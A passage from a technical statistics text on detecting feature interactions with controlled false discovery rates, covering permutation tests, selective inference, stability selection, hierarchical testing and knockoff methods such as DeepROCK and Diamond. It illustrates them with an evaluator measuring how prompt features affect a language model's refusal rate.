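Including both main effects in the regression solves that example, but the shuffled data can then be too noisy. If main effects explain 75% of the variance in refusals, shuffling turns that 75% into noise, and the product coefficients spread twice as widely as they would by chance in the real data. Comparing t-statistics instead of coefficients corrects for this in a regression, but flexible models have no such simple correction. A network can pick up apparent interactions while learning main effects, and a shuffled response gives it no main effects to learn.

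A better version shuffles only what main effects fail to explain. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) starts by fitting an additive model $F_A$, which contains main effects of any shape but no interactions. It then builds artificial responses

$$\tilde y_i = F_A(x_i) + \left(y_{\pi(i)} - F_A(x_{\pi(i)})\right)$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the observations. Each input keeps its own fitted main effects and receives another input's residual. The analyst fits the full model to each artificial dataset and records the same interaction statistic as in the real one. The method's own statistic, $H^2_{jk}$, is the share of variance in the model's average response to $x_j$ and $x_k$ together that the sum of its average responses to each one cannot reproduce.

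In a test with 5,000 observations and 100 variables, this procedure recovered a three-way interaction among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and a two-way interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$. It found no evidence of an interaction involving $x_6$, which had a strongly curved main effect. However, the variables were independent, so this curvature could not show up as a false interaction between $x_6$ and a correlated variable.

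Residual shuffling comes closer to the right null but doesn't always match it. If the additive model misses part of a main effect, that part ends up in the residuals, and shuffling breaks its link to the variable it belongs to. The artificial data then lack the structure that can imitate an interaction in the real data. The method also assumes that residuals are interchangeable. When a refusal rate is estimated from 20 answers, its sampling variance is about five times as large at a true rate of 50% as at 5%, so residuals from these two kinds of prompt can't be swapped.

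An alternative is to simulate the response from a model with only main effects. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants*, a breast cancer study, did this for 72 candidate interactions. It drew artificial case and control labels from a logistic regression without interactions, tested all 72 interactions and recorded the smallest p-value, repeating this 10,000 times. A researcher studying refusals could simulate 20 answers per prompt in the same way, but prompts with identical recorded features may still have different refusal rates. Her simulation would need to include that variation, or its null distribution would be too narrow.

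Recording the smallest p-value in each simulated dataset also accounts for the search. If this value falls below 0.0004 in 5% of the datasets, 0.0004 is the cutoff for a familywise error rate of 5%. This method has somewhat more power than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for the dependence between overlapping products, and it needs fewer repetitions. A permutation p-value from $B$ shuffles cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so testing each of 435 pairs separately with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 8,699 shuffles.

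Shuffling can also estimate an FDR. *A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions* (2012) divides the average number of pairs that exceed a cutoff in the shuffled data by the number that exceed it in the real data. If these numbers are 4 and 40, the estimated FDR is 10%. The estimate is slightly too high because the shuffled count includes the pairs that really interact.

### Testing whether a random forest is additive

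Mentch and Hooker (2016), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, test for interactions without shuffling or specifying the interactions' shape. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. If each tree uses a small random subsample of the data, the forest's predictions are approximately normal in large samples, and the variation among trees gives an estimate of the predictions' covariance.

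For two features, Mentch and Hooker choose a grid of test points, such as four levels of each, and compute the forest's prediction $\hat F_{ij}$ at every point. With $\hat f_{i\cdot}$ and $\hat f_{\cdot j}$ for the row and column averages and $\bar F$ for the overall average, the part that main effects cannot explain is

$$\hat F_{ij} - \hat f_{i\cdot} - \hat f_{\cdot j} + \bar F$$

The test combines these differences, weighted by their estimated covariance, into one statistic. If the predictions are additive on average, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution, with 9 degrees of freedom for a 4 × 4 grid. To check one pair among many features, the test compares the differences at several settings of the remaining features. This matches the general definition of an interaction, which does not depend on products.

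The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated datasets in which the test rejected additivity at the 5% level. Each dataset had 500 observations of independent features, uniform between 0 and 1. The second number in each cell is for a variant of the test that uses a finer grid and tests random combinations of the differences.

| True function | Noise s.d. 0.5 | Noise s.d. 0.25 | Noise s.d. 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
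| $e^{x_1} + \sin(\pi x_2)$, additive | 0.8%, 4.5% | 0.8%, 6.0% | 0.7%, 5.9% |
| $x_1x_2$ | 8.5%, 30.5% | 70.2%, 92.7% | 100%, 100% |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.7%, 2.8% | 94.8%, 99.8% |
| $\tfrac12\left(1+\sin 2\pi(x_1+x_2)\right)$ | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A test that leaves the interaction's shape open loses considerable power when the true interaction is a product. For $x_1x_2$ with the most noise, an ordinary t-test of the product coefficient would detect the interaction about 96% of the time, compared with 8.5% or 30.5% for the forest. The sine function in the last row has no main effects, so a search that relies on hierarchy would miss its interaction. A search over products would also miss it, because the product coefficient is exactly zero. The forest always finds this interaction.

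The low false positive rate for curved main effects is encouraging, but it was measured on independent features. If features are correlated, the forest may learn an interaction instead of a curve, as the earlier network learned $x_1x_2$ instead of $x_1^2$, and the test would report it. Mentch and Hooker also test for interactions between groups of features, such as pollutants versus elevation and abundance in a study of bird populations. An evaluator could use such a group test to check whether any prompt feature interacts with any persona before testing each pair at the 5% level.

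### Conditioning on the search

Selective inference tests a term on the same data used to select it, but computes the p-value from a different distribution. That distribution describes how large the estimate would be by chance among datasets in which the same search selects the same terms.

Suppose the columns are uncorrelated and the researcher keeps only the term with the largest test statistic. It is 3.1, and the runner-up is 2.8. The ordinary p-value is 0.0019. But she would have tested this term only if its statistic exceeded 2.8 in size, so the relevant probability is

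$$P(|Z| > 3.1 \,\mid\, |Z| > 2.8) = \frac{0.0019}{0.0051} \approx 0.38$$

Had the statistic been 6, the same calculation would give about 0.0000004. When two real effects are nearly equal, however, conditioning can give the larger one a high p-value. With statistics of 8.1 and 8.0, that p-value is 0.44, although both effects are obvious. Keeping two terms instead of one avoids this, because the cutoff then comes from the third-largest statistic.

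Suzumura and colleagues apply this idea to a search that keeps the $k$ terms with the largest absolute inner products with the response. With correlated columns, the event that a particular set of $k$ terms is selected can be written as a list of linear inequalities on the response. Selecting 10 terms from 465 gives 9,110 inequalities, including those that fix the signs. Given these inequalities and the parts of the data unrelated to the coefficient being tested, the coefficient's estimate follows a normal distribution truncated at two points, which is used to compute the p-value.

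With higher-order products, the list of inequalities becomes too long to write down, so Suzumura and colleagues arrange the candidates in a tree. The product of weapon and fiction sits below weapon, and its products with further features sit below it. Multiplying 0/1 features can only turn ones into zeros, so if the positive responses on prompts with both weapon and fiction add up to 1.8 and the negative ones to −0.9, no term below that product can have an inner product with absolute value above 1.8. If the tenth-best term so far has an absolute value of 2.5, the search can skip the branch. A similar bound identifies inequalities that cannot affect the two cutoff points.

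The method avoids a lot of computation when features are rare. With 5,000 features and products of up to five of them, there are more than $10^{16}$ candidates. The computation took about one second when 90% of the values were zero and about four seconds when 70% were. In simulations with one real three-way interaction, selective inference detected it more often than data splitting in almost all settings. On five public datasets, where the real terms are unknown, it usually reported more significant terms than data splitting, for example 29 against 3 of the 30 selected in a dataset of blog posts.

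*Fast and More Powerful Selective Inference for Sparse High-order Interaction Model* (Das, Duy and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to terms selected by the lasso. An earlier method conditioned on both the selected terms and the signs of their coefficients. Conditioning on the signs keeps the calculation simple but discards information, which lowers power. Das and colleagues vary the response along a line, follow the lasso solution as it changes, and collect every interval in which the lasso selects the same terms.

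In their simulations, this method, the earlier one and data splitting all kept the false positive rate to the 5% level, and this method had the highest power. They also applied it to HIV drug resistance, with 30 mutations and about 1.07 billion possible products. The average time to trace the line for one term was at most about 240 seconds. Without pruning the tree, the calculation ran for more than a day once they allowed products of eight or more mutations. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, reduce the computing time further by calculating upper and lower bounds on the p-value during the search. The search can stop when both bounds are on the same side of 5%.

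These guarantees assume that the response is normally distributed, with a covariance that is known or estimated from other data. Refusal shares based on 20 answers fit this assumption poorly when most of the shares are 0 or 1. The penalty must also be fixed in advance, because choosing it by cross-validation on the same data adds a selection step that the p-value would have to account for.

The choice of null is a more serious limitation for interactions. The test checks whether a term's coefficient is zero in the best linear approximation that uses only the selected terms. If the search selects weapon × English but not weapon, the product has a nonzero coefficient in that approximation, and a tiny p-value is correct. The researcher can avoid mistaking a main effect for an interaction in this way by forcing the main effects into the final regression. She still has to correct for the number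 of selected terms, since each test has its own 5% error rate.

### Stability selection

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, works with any selection method and needs no p-values. The researcher applies her method to many random halves of the data and keeps the terms selected in at least a share $\tau$ of them. If there are $p$ candidates and the method selects $q$ terms from each half on average, the expected number of false selections satisfies

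$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau - 1)\,p}$$

With 465 candidates, 10 terms per half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound on the expected number of false selections is $100/(0.8 \times 465) \approx 0.27$. She can get exactly 10 terms by taking the first 10 to enter the lasso path. Either taking 20 terms or lowering the threshold to 0.6 would raise the bound to 1.08. Since the false discovery proportion never exceeds the number of false selections, the FDR is also at most 27%.

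*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) gives a short proof for a version that splits the data into two separate halves each time. Suppose a null term has a probability of at most $q/p$, here 2.2%, of being selected from a random half. The probability that it is selected from both halves of a split is then at most $(q/p)^2$, or 0.046%. A term selected from 90% of all halves must have been selected from both halves in at least 80% of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this for a null term is at most 0.046%/0.8, or 0.058%. Summed over 465 terms, this gives an expected number of false selections of at most 0.27.

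The 2.2% figure assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the null terms are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change their chances of selection, separately or jointly. Product columns clearly violate exchangeability, because weapon × English is much more likely to be selected than a product of two irrelevant features. If a null product has a 60% chance of selection from each half, it alone contributes $0.36/0.8 = 0.45$ to the bound, which already exceeds the supposed total.

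Shah and Samworth remove both assumptions by bounding a different quantity. Their theorem limits the expected number of selected terms that each have at most a $q/p$ chance of being selected from a random half of the data, whether those terms are null or real. The limit is again 0.27 in this example. With 50 splits, it falls to about 0.09 if the share of splits in which both halves select such a term has a single-peaked distribution, which they find realistic in simulations.

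As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, this version no longer controls the expected number of false selections. The difference matters for interactions because a product that stands in for a missing square has a nonzero coefficient in every half of the data, so it can be perfectly stable. Stability selection is good at removing terms that depend on a few unusual prompts, but it cannot detect an error that appears in every subsample.

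### Testing along a hierarchy

Hierarchy can also set the order of testing in a procedure that controls an error rate. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) places hypotheses on a directed graph without cycles and tests each one only after rejecting all its parents. With 30 features, the 30 main effects have no parents, and each of the 435 pairwise interactions has two main effects as parents. The procedure tests weapon × fiction only after rejecting both the hypothesis that weapon has no main effect and the hypothesis that fiction has none.

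Its guarantee covers the FDR over the whole graph under these conditions:

- the researcher fixes the graph before testing
- each null hypothesis has a valid p-value, meaning that the chance of a value at or below $t$ is at most $t$
- the threshold at each level depends only on earlier rejections and on the p-values at that level
- the thresholds suit the dependence between the p-values.

The standard thresholds are valid for independent or positively dependent p-values. Stricter thresholds are valid under any dependence, and one version uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli divisor, about 6.7 for 465 hypotheses. With no edges in the graph, the procedure is the same as Benjamini-Hochberg. It remains valid when the same noise inflates both a main effect and its products, as long as the thresholds allow for that dependence, unlike choosing ten main effects informally and then correcting for their 45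 pairs.

This does not help with an interaction between features that have no main effects. The researcher can instead change the starting hypotheses so that each states that a feature has no main effect and takes part in no interaction. If two features interact, both parent hypotheses are then false by definition, even when the model refuses only if exactly one of the two features is present. But each parent's test must cover 30 terms at once, so it may miss a single modest interaction among them.

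An FDR over the whole graph can also hide a high proportion of false interactions. If the procedure selects 20 real main effects and 5 pairs, and 2 of the pairs are null, the false discovery proportion is 8% overall but 40% among the pairs. Gablenz and Sabatti (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, warn that picking out the most specific findings afterwards breaks the FDR guarantee. Their method controls the FDR of the specific findings directly. It uses e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 under the null, and allows any dependence between them. For 10 findings among 465 hypotheses at a 10% FDR, each e-value must meet a demanding threshold of 465.

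### Data splitting

The simplest valid approach is to search for interactions in one part of the data and test them on the rest. The search can use a lasso, a neural network or the researcher's own intuition, and the tests need to correct only for the number of interactions shortlisted. When testing, the researcher can also add squared terms and main effects that the search left out.

Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for both stages. Suppose one of 435 pairs is real, and its t-statistic has an expected value of 4 in the full data and about 2.8 in each half. If the analyst shortlists the ten strongest pairs from the first half, the real one makes the list about 71% of the time. It then has about a 50% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, 2.81, in the second half. The overall chance of detecting it is 36%, compared with 56% for testing all 435 pairs on the full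 data with a Bonferroni correction. Splitting is therefore a poor choice when valid p-values are available for every candidate. It is more useful when the search is too complicated for any of the other methods.

Suzumura and colleagues also object that a different random split can produce a different list. Shiraishi and colleagues add that splitting requires independent observations. Many prompts in an evaluation are small variations on one template, and placing some in each half would let the same chance pattern appear in both the search and the test. The researcher should therefore keep all prompts from a template in the same half.

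### Confirmation runs

A researcher who can query the model again can use all 2,000 prompts for the search and write new ones to test the shortlist, instead of dividing her data. Geneticists do something similar with a second group of patients. *Hypothesis-Based Analysis of Gene-Gene Interactions and Risk of Myocardial Infarction* shortlisted every pair whose p-value was within three orders of magnitude of its significance threshold and tested those pairs in a separate sample. A generous shortlist is sensible because the second test keeps out the false findings.

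The new run needs new prompts. Sampling more answers to the old ones reduces the noise in each refusal share, but it doesn't remove any accidental pattern in the set of prompts she collected. If she reads exact probabilities, repeating the old prompts adds no information.

For each shortlisted pair, she can take new base prompts and write four versions of each, one with neither feature, two with one feature alone, and one with both. When she computes the interaction from the four refusal shares, any additive effects of the rest of the prompt cancel. She then averages the interaction over base prompts and computes the standard error from its variation between them.

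Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across base prompts, and she wants a 90% chance of confirming a real interaction while correcting for ten tests. The average interaction must then be about 4.09 standard errors from zero. That takes about 600 base prompts for an interaction of 5 points and 150 for one of 10 points. Testing all 435 pairs this way would require more than forty times as many prompts as testing ten, even before adjusting for the stricter threshold.

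The run also gives a better estimate of each interaction's size. If a real interaction is 5 points and its estimate in the original search has a standard error of 2 points, that estimate passes a Bonferroni correction for 435 pairs only when it exceeds 7.7 points. Any estimate of this interaction that passes is therefore at least 50% too large. The new estimate doesn't have this bias if she reports it whether or not it is significant.

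Fresh prompts from the same source do not correct a wrong null. In the earlier example of requests for technical detail, new user prompts would reproduce the false interaction with a smaller standard error. Writing the four versions by hand removes this confounding only if the edits leave the request for technical detail unchanged. Adding a weapon to a cooking question may change its topic, its length and what the user seems to want, and the model may be responding to any of these.

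A larger run doesn't determine the scale for measuring interactions either, so the researcher has to specify it, along with any minimum effect size, before she sees the new answers.

The four versions also give equal weight to combinations of features that may occur at very different rates in real use. If only one prompt in 10,000 has both features, an interaction of 30 percentage points changes the overall refusal rate by 0.003 points. Such an interaction may still matter to an auditor looking for rare failures. She can draw the base prompts from real use and report how often each combination occurs there, so that readers can tell a common behaviour from one that her edits produced.

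## The case for setting an error rate: knockoff variables

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a column in a regression. It has the same correlations with the other columns as the original, but it carries no further information about the response. If a product of two features explains refusals no better than its knockoff, the researcher has no reason to report an interaction. The method needs neither p-values nor new prompts, and in a linear model with Gaussian noise it controls the FDR exactly, even in small samples. There is much weaker evidence that it controls the FDR for pairs of features in a neural network.

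### Building the copies

Barber and Candès start from the linear model $y = X\beta + z$ with Gaussian noise $z$, and scale each column of $X$ to unit length. The inner products between the columns form the matrix $\Sigma = X^\top X$. If the columns are centred, these are their correlations. The matrix of knockoffs, $\tilde X$, must satisfy

$$\tilde X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma, \qquad X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$$

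The knockoffs are therefore correlated with one another as the originals are, and each knockoff correlates with the other original columns as the column it copies does. A column's correlation with its own knockoff is $1 - s_j$. The analyst wants $s_j$ to be large, because when a column and its knockoff are nearly identical, it is hard to attribute a real effect to the column rather than the knockoff.

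The formula for the knockoffs is

$$\tilde X = X\left(I - \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s)\right) + \tilde U C$$

where the columns of $\tilde U$ are orthogonal to one another and to $X$, and $C$ gives the knockoffs the right inner products. Since $\tilde U$ needs as many new dimensions as $X$ has columns, there must be at least twice as many observations as columns. With fewer observations, but still more than there are columns, the analyst can estimate the noise variance and add artificial observations, with zeros for every variable and simulated noise for the response. The guarantee is then approximate.

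The two conditions on $\tilde X$ imply a swap property. If the analyst swaps any column with its knockoff, every inner product between columns of the combined matrix $[X\ \tilde X]$ stays the same.

### The difference statistic and the threshold

The analyst fits a lasso to the originals and knockoffs together. Let $Z_j$ be the penalty at which column $j$ first enters the model as the penalty falls, and $\tilde Z_j$ the penalty at which its knockoff enters. The difference statistic is

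$$W_j = \max(Z_j, \tilde Z_j)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(Z_j - \tilde Z_j)$$

A large positive value means the original entered early and ahead of its knockoff. Other statistics work too, such as the absolute coefficient of the original minus that of the knockoff. Swapping a column with its knockoff must reverse the sign of $W_j$ and leave the other variables' statistics unchanged.

For any cutoff $t$ above zero, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of statistics that are at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number that are $-t$ or less. For a target FDR of $q$, the threshold $T$ is the smallest cutoff that satisfies

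$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

and the method selects every column with $W_j \ge T$. Suppose the target is 10%, and that 24 statistics are at least 2 while one is −2 or less. The ratio is 2/24, or 8.3%, so a cutoff of 2 is acceptable. If lowering the cutoff to 1.9 adds two positive statistics and one negative one, the ratio becomes 3/26, or 11.5%, which is too high.

The negative statistics can stand in for false discoveries because a null $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If column $j$ has no effect, the inner products of $X_j$ and $\tilde X_j$ with the response depend only on the noise and the other columns, and both have the same correlations with those columns. Swapping $X_j$ and $\tilde X_j$ therefore gives equally likely data but reverses the sign of $W_j$. Barber and Candès prove that the signs of all null statistics are independent fair coin flips, whatever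 the sizes of the statistics and the signs of the non-null ones.

Let $V^+$ be the number of null statistics at or above $T$, and $V^-$ the number at or below $-T$. By the definition of $T$,

$$\text{false discovery proportion} \le q\cdot\frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}$$

For a cutoff of zero, the last fraction has an expected value of at most 1, which follows from the binomial distribution of the coin flips. A martingale argument shows that this bound still holds when the data determine $T$, so the FDR is at most $q$.

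Shuffling the rows of $X$ is an easier way to make copies, but it doesn't control the FDR when the columns are correlated. Barber and Candès simulated 300 observations of 100 variables, 30 of which had real effects, with pairwise correlations of about 0.3. With a target of 20%, the FDR was 12.29% for knockoffs and 45.61% for shuffled copies. Shuffling preserves the correlations among the copies but removes their correlations with the original columns. A null column correlated with columns that have real effects therefore tends to score higher than its shuffled copy.

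### Short lists

Because of the 1 in the numerator of the threshold, the method must select at least ten terms or none when the target is 10%. If a study has only three real terms, and their statistics are the three largest in size, the next seven must all be positive for the method to select anything at that point. Each of those seven is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the chance of this is 1 in 128. Even with very strong effects, the method would find the three real terms less than 1% of the time.

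Barber and Candès also give a version without the 1, but they prove a weaker guarantee for it. If the method selects $R$ terms and $V$ of them are null, the expected value of $V/(R + 1/q)$ is at most $q$. When $q$ is 10%, a method that always selected one false term and nothing else would satisfy this bound, because 1/11 is about 9%. If no term is real, the version without the 1 selects something whenever the statistic with the largest absolute value is positive. That happens at least half the time, so its FDR is at least 50%.

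### Products as ordinary columns

A researcher with 30 features can treat their 435 pairwise products as ordinary columns of the linear model, which is why she needs at least 930 prompts. With 2,000 prompts she could include up to 44 features and all their pairs. The knockoff of weapon × fiction imitates the product column. It is not the product of a knockoff weapon and a knockoff fiction, and its entries are not zeros and ones. Swapping it with the original product leaves the weapon and fiction columns untouched, so the proof covers products without any change.

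She can also compute the threshold from the 435 products alone, because the coin-flip property holds for any subset of the columns. The guarantee then applies to interactions alone, so a large number of real main effects cannot offset a high proportion of false pairs. However, main effects no longer count toward the list's minimum length of ten.

Correlation between the columns lowers power. The least-squares coefficients of a column and its knockoff differ by $\beta_j$ on average, with a variance of $2\sigma^2/s_j$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose a column is uncorrelated with all the others and has an expected t-statistic of 4 in the ordinary regression. If $s_j = 1$, the expected difference is 2.8 standard errors. But the simplest construction gives every column the same $s_j$, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If the regression also contains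 a feature and its product with English, which had a correlation of 0.95 in the earlier example, $s_j$ can be at most 0.1. The expected difference for the uncorrelated column then falls to 0.9 standard errors. Choosing each $s_j$ separately confines most of the loss of power to the overlapping columns, as does centring independent features before multiplying them.

Guan, Ren and Apley (2025), in *One-at-a-time knockoffs*, attribute much of the original knockoff method's loss of power to doubling the number of columns. They replace only one column with its knockoff at a time, so a regression with 465 columns stays at 465. Their method found more real effects than the original in simulations. Its basic version controls the FDR only in large samples and under limits on the correlations, but an extra calibration step restores exact control.

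The linear model also has to be correct, including its assumption of Gaussian noise. Refusal shares based on 20 answers fit that assumption poorly. If the model omits a squared term, a product term that stands in for it can beat its knockoff as easily as a real interaction would.

### Model-X knockoffs and the trouble with pairs

Candès and three colleagues introduced a second kind of knockoff in 2018, called model-X, which does not require a linear model. The response can depend on the features in any way, but the analyst must know how the features themselves are distributed. The knockoffs must not use the response, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. For Gaussian features with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, this holds if

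$$\tilde X \mid X \sim N\left(X - \mathrm{diag}(s)\Sigma^{-1}X,\; 2\,\mathrm{diag}(s) - \mathrm{diag}(s)\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s)\right)$$

For other distributions, researchers usually train a generative network to produce the knockoffs. If an evaluator assigns each prompt feature by an independent coin flip, a fresh set of flips is a valid knockoff. Knockoffs are much harder to produce for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are zero on most inputs.

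Model-X knockoffs can test any single feature against the null hypothesis that it adds no information about the response once the other features are known. They do not extend directly to pairs. Reversing the sign of one pair's statistic would require swapping at least one of its features with its knockoff. With 30 features, each feature belongs to 29 pairs, so swapping one would also change the statistics of the other 28, and the signs could not be independent coin flips.

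Main effects cause another problem. Suppose weapon and fiction both raise refusals, but their effects only add. The pair is then null because the features don't interact, even though each has its own effect. Swapping weapon with its knockoff moves weapon's main effect to the wrong column, producing data that could not plausibly have occurred. The coin-flip argument therefore fails for exactly those null pairs that look most like interactions.

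Adding the products as extra features does not help, because a model-X knockoff of $x_1x_2$ would need the same joint distribution with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the product itself. Those two features determine the product, so its only valid knockoff is an identical copy, and $W_j$ is always zero. Fixed-design knockoffs avoid this because they match only inner products, not the whole distribution.

### DeepROCK

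*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) trained a neural network on the features and their knockoffs, then compared interaction scores for pairs of these inputs. Each feature and its knockoff feed into a shared unit through two weights, which start equal and compete during training. These units form a coupling layer, which greatly increased power in the paper's simulations.

Existing measures of interaction did not control the FDR, because two features with strong main effects tended to score highly as a pair even when they did not interact. DeepROCK therefore divides each pair's score by the square root of the product of the two features' individual scores. With this calibration, the FDR in simulations stayed well below the target of 20%.

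### Diamond

Diamond, a method by Chen and colleagues, replaces this division with a regression and works with many kinds of model. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, according to UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*.

With 30 features, Diamond generates 30 knockoffs and trains a model on all 60 columns. It then scores every pair except those that combine a feature with its own knockoff. For neural networks, the usual score is the Expected Hessian:

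$$e_{ij} = \sum_x E\left[(x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\,\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $x'$ is another input chosen at random, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The second derivative measures how much the effect of one feature changes with the other. It would be zero if the network had learned an additive function exactly, but real networks only approximate one. Their errors are probably larger for features that strongly affect the output.

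Diamond's correction step treats each score as a sum of several parts:

$$e_{ij} = g_i(m_i) + g_j(m_j) + b_{ij} + s_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the scores of the two features on their own, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ are smooth curves. The term $b_{ij}$ allows for biases that depend only on which features are in the pair. Diamond fits the curves and biases by weighted regression across all the pairs, and takes the residual as the interaction score $s_{ij}$. This assumes that few pairs interact, so that the fitted part mostly reflects main effects and bias. A real interaction can also raise the individual scores of its two features, and the correction may then remove some of the interaction.

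### Counting the knockoff pairs

After the correction, Diamond ranks the pairs by $s_{ij}$ and estimates how many of the original pairs above a cutoff are false. Let $K$ be the number of pairs above the cutoff with at least one knockoff, $K_2$ the number with two, and $O$ the number with none. The estimated FDR is

$$\frac{K - 2K_2}{O}$$

and Diamond uses the lowest cutoff that keeps it at or below the target. If $K = 9$, $K_2 = 3$ and $O = 20$, the estimate is (9 − 6)/20 = 0.15. DeepROCK uses the same numerator but divides by all 29 pairs above the cutoff, which gives 0.10. Diamond's denominator is the better choice, because the researcher reports only the 20 original pairs.

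The numerator comes from a method for detecting linked fragments of proteins. It assumes that false pairs arise in two ways. Some join a relevant feature to an irrelevant one, and the irrelevant member is equally likely to be an original or a knockoff. Each such pair with a knockoff therefore stands for one false original pair. Other false pairs contain no relevant feature, and their members are equally likely to be two originals, two knockoffs, or one of each in either order. For every false original pair of this kind there should be three pairs with knockoffs, one of which has two. The expected number of false original pairs is then

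$$(K - 3K_2) + K_2 = K - 2K_2$$

In the example, the three pairs with two knockoffs account for all nine pairs with at least one knockoff, and they imply three false pairs among the 20.

The estimate is unstable on short lists. It would have been 0.05 if four of the nine pairs had contained two knockoffs, 0.25 if only two had, and negative if five had.

### Tests on simulated data

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten functions that mix main effects with interactions of various shapes. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, half for training, and 30 features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, ten of which affected the response. They repeated each simulation 20 times with a target FDR of 0.2. Diamond's FDR stayed below the target with every model they tried, including multilayer perceptrons, transformers and tree ensembles. Power was lower with a convolutional network, which suits this kind of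 data poorly. Without the correction step, the FDR exceeded the target.

Two of the alternatives computed a permutation p-value for each pair and then applied either the Benjamini-Hochberg or the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. Both failed to control the FDR. Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid under any dependence between the tests, so the p-values must have been wrong.

Another alternative used knockoffs to estimate an FDR for each feature and gave each pair the higher of its two features' rates. This also failed, because two features can both be relevant without interacting. For example, one of the ten functions is the sum of four separate parts, with three, two, two and three features, so at most eight pairs interact. A method that correctly finds all ten relevant features would report all 45 of their pairs, and at least 82% would be false.

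The simulations were a fair test of the correction step, because the same function included many pairs of features that both matter but do not interact. However, the features were independent, so curved main effects could not produce false interactions.

The independence of the simulated features also undermines the test of robustness to bad knockoffs. Chen and colleagues shuffled each feature separately to produce what they call invalid knockoffs, and found that Diamond still controlled the FDR. But a shuffled copy of an independent feature is very nearly a valid knockoff. When Barber and Candès simulated correlated variables, using shuffled copies led to an FDR more than twice the target. Chen and colleagues' simulations therefore do not test how Diamond behaves with poor knockoffs of correlated features.

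### The fruit-fly data

Chen and colleagues also applied Diamond to 7,809 stretches of DNA from fruit-fly embryos. The response was whether each stretch acted as an enhancer, a sequence that increases the activity of a gene. Of the 36 features, 23 measured how strongly different transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) bound to the DNA, and 13 measured chemical modifications of the proteins that package it. Biologists had already compiled a list of physical interactions between the transcription factors.

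| Model | Diamond's top five pairs on the list |
|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 3 |
| Tree ensembles | 3 |
| Factorization machine | 4 |
| Transformer | 5 |

None of the top five pairs from either permutation method was on the list. The comparison favours Diamond, but it does not measure an error rate, because the list is incomplete and two proteins that bind to each other need not have a non-additive effect on enhancers. Another model, a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, gave all but one of its reported pairs the same estimated FDR, so it hardly ranked them.

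DeepROCK's results on the same data allow a rough check against its target false discovery rate of 10%. With one measure of interaction, it reported 17 pairs. Nine were on the list, three more were in a database of experimentally verified interactions, and the remaining five (29%) had neither kind of support. With another measure, it reported 14 pairs, of which three (21%) had neither. If all the unsupported pairs were false, the proportion of false discoveries would be two to three times the target.

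Both papers explain such pairs by transitive effects. For example, Diamond reported an interaction between the proteins Twist and Zeste, and Chen and colleagues name six other proteins known to interact with both. This is weak support, because one could justify almost any pair with enough intermediaries to choose from.

They also acknowledge that Diamond cannot separate direct interactions from transitive ones, but they count both as non-additive. Whether a transitive interaction is non-additive depends on which features the researcher has recorded. If the response is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, no term contains both $x_1$ and $x_3$, so they do not interact, and reporting them as a pair is a false discovery. If $x_2$ is unrecorded and depends on $x_3$, the response may be non-additive in $x_1$ and $x_3$.

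### Control that is observed, not proved

Chen and colleagues write that Diamond guarantees FDR control, but they state no theorem for pairs. Knockoff theory covers single features, and the extension to pairs relies on the counting argument and the simulations. The counting argument omits false pairs made of two relevant features, such as weapon and fiction when their effects add. This may do little harm for protein fragments, but for interactions these pairs are the most likely to score highly. Diamond relies on the correction step to lower their scores to the level of the knockoff pairs, and there is no proof that it always does.

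Diamond's threshold also lacks the 1 that Barber and Candès add. If no features interact and the correction works perfectly, every pair is equally likely to rank first. Thirty features and their knockoffs give 1,740 pairs, of which 435 contain no knockoff, so an original pair ranks first a quarter of the time. At a cutoff that admits only this pair, the estimated FDR is zero, so Diamond reports the pair. The true FDR in this case is therefore at least 25%, whether the target is 20% or 1%. All ten simulated functions contain interactions, so the simulations could not reveal this problem. A researcher can check for it by running Diamond on responses simulated from a model with only main effects.

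Even an accurate error rate applies only to the list as a whole. UW-Madison's announcement presents it as the odds that a particular interaction is false, but interactions near the cutoff are usually more likely to be false than those at the top of the list.

Diamond also has to train its own model. It cannot directly explain a network already in use, because that network has no inputs for the knockoffs. The researcher studying refusals could instead train a new network to predict the language model's refusals from her 30 features and their knockoffs. Diamond's findings would then describe how refusals depend on the recorded features, but only so far as the new network had learned this. The choice of model can greatly affect the findings. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Diamond selected an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, when used with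 three kinds of model. With a transformer, it instead selected two other pairs, age with sex and blood pressure with high-density lipoproteins.

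## Whether interactions in language models come with their main effects

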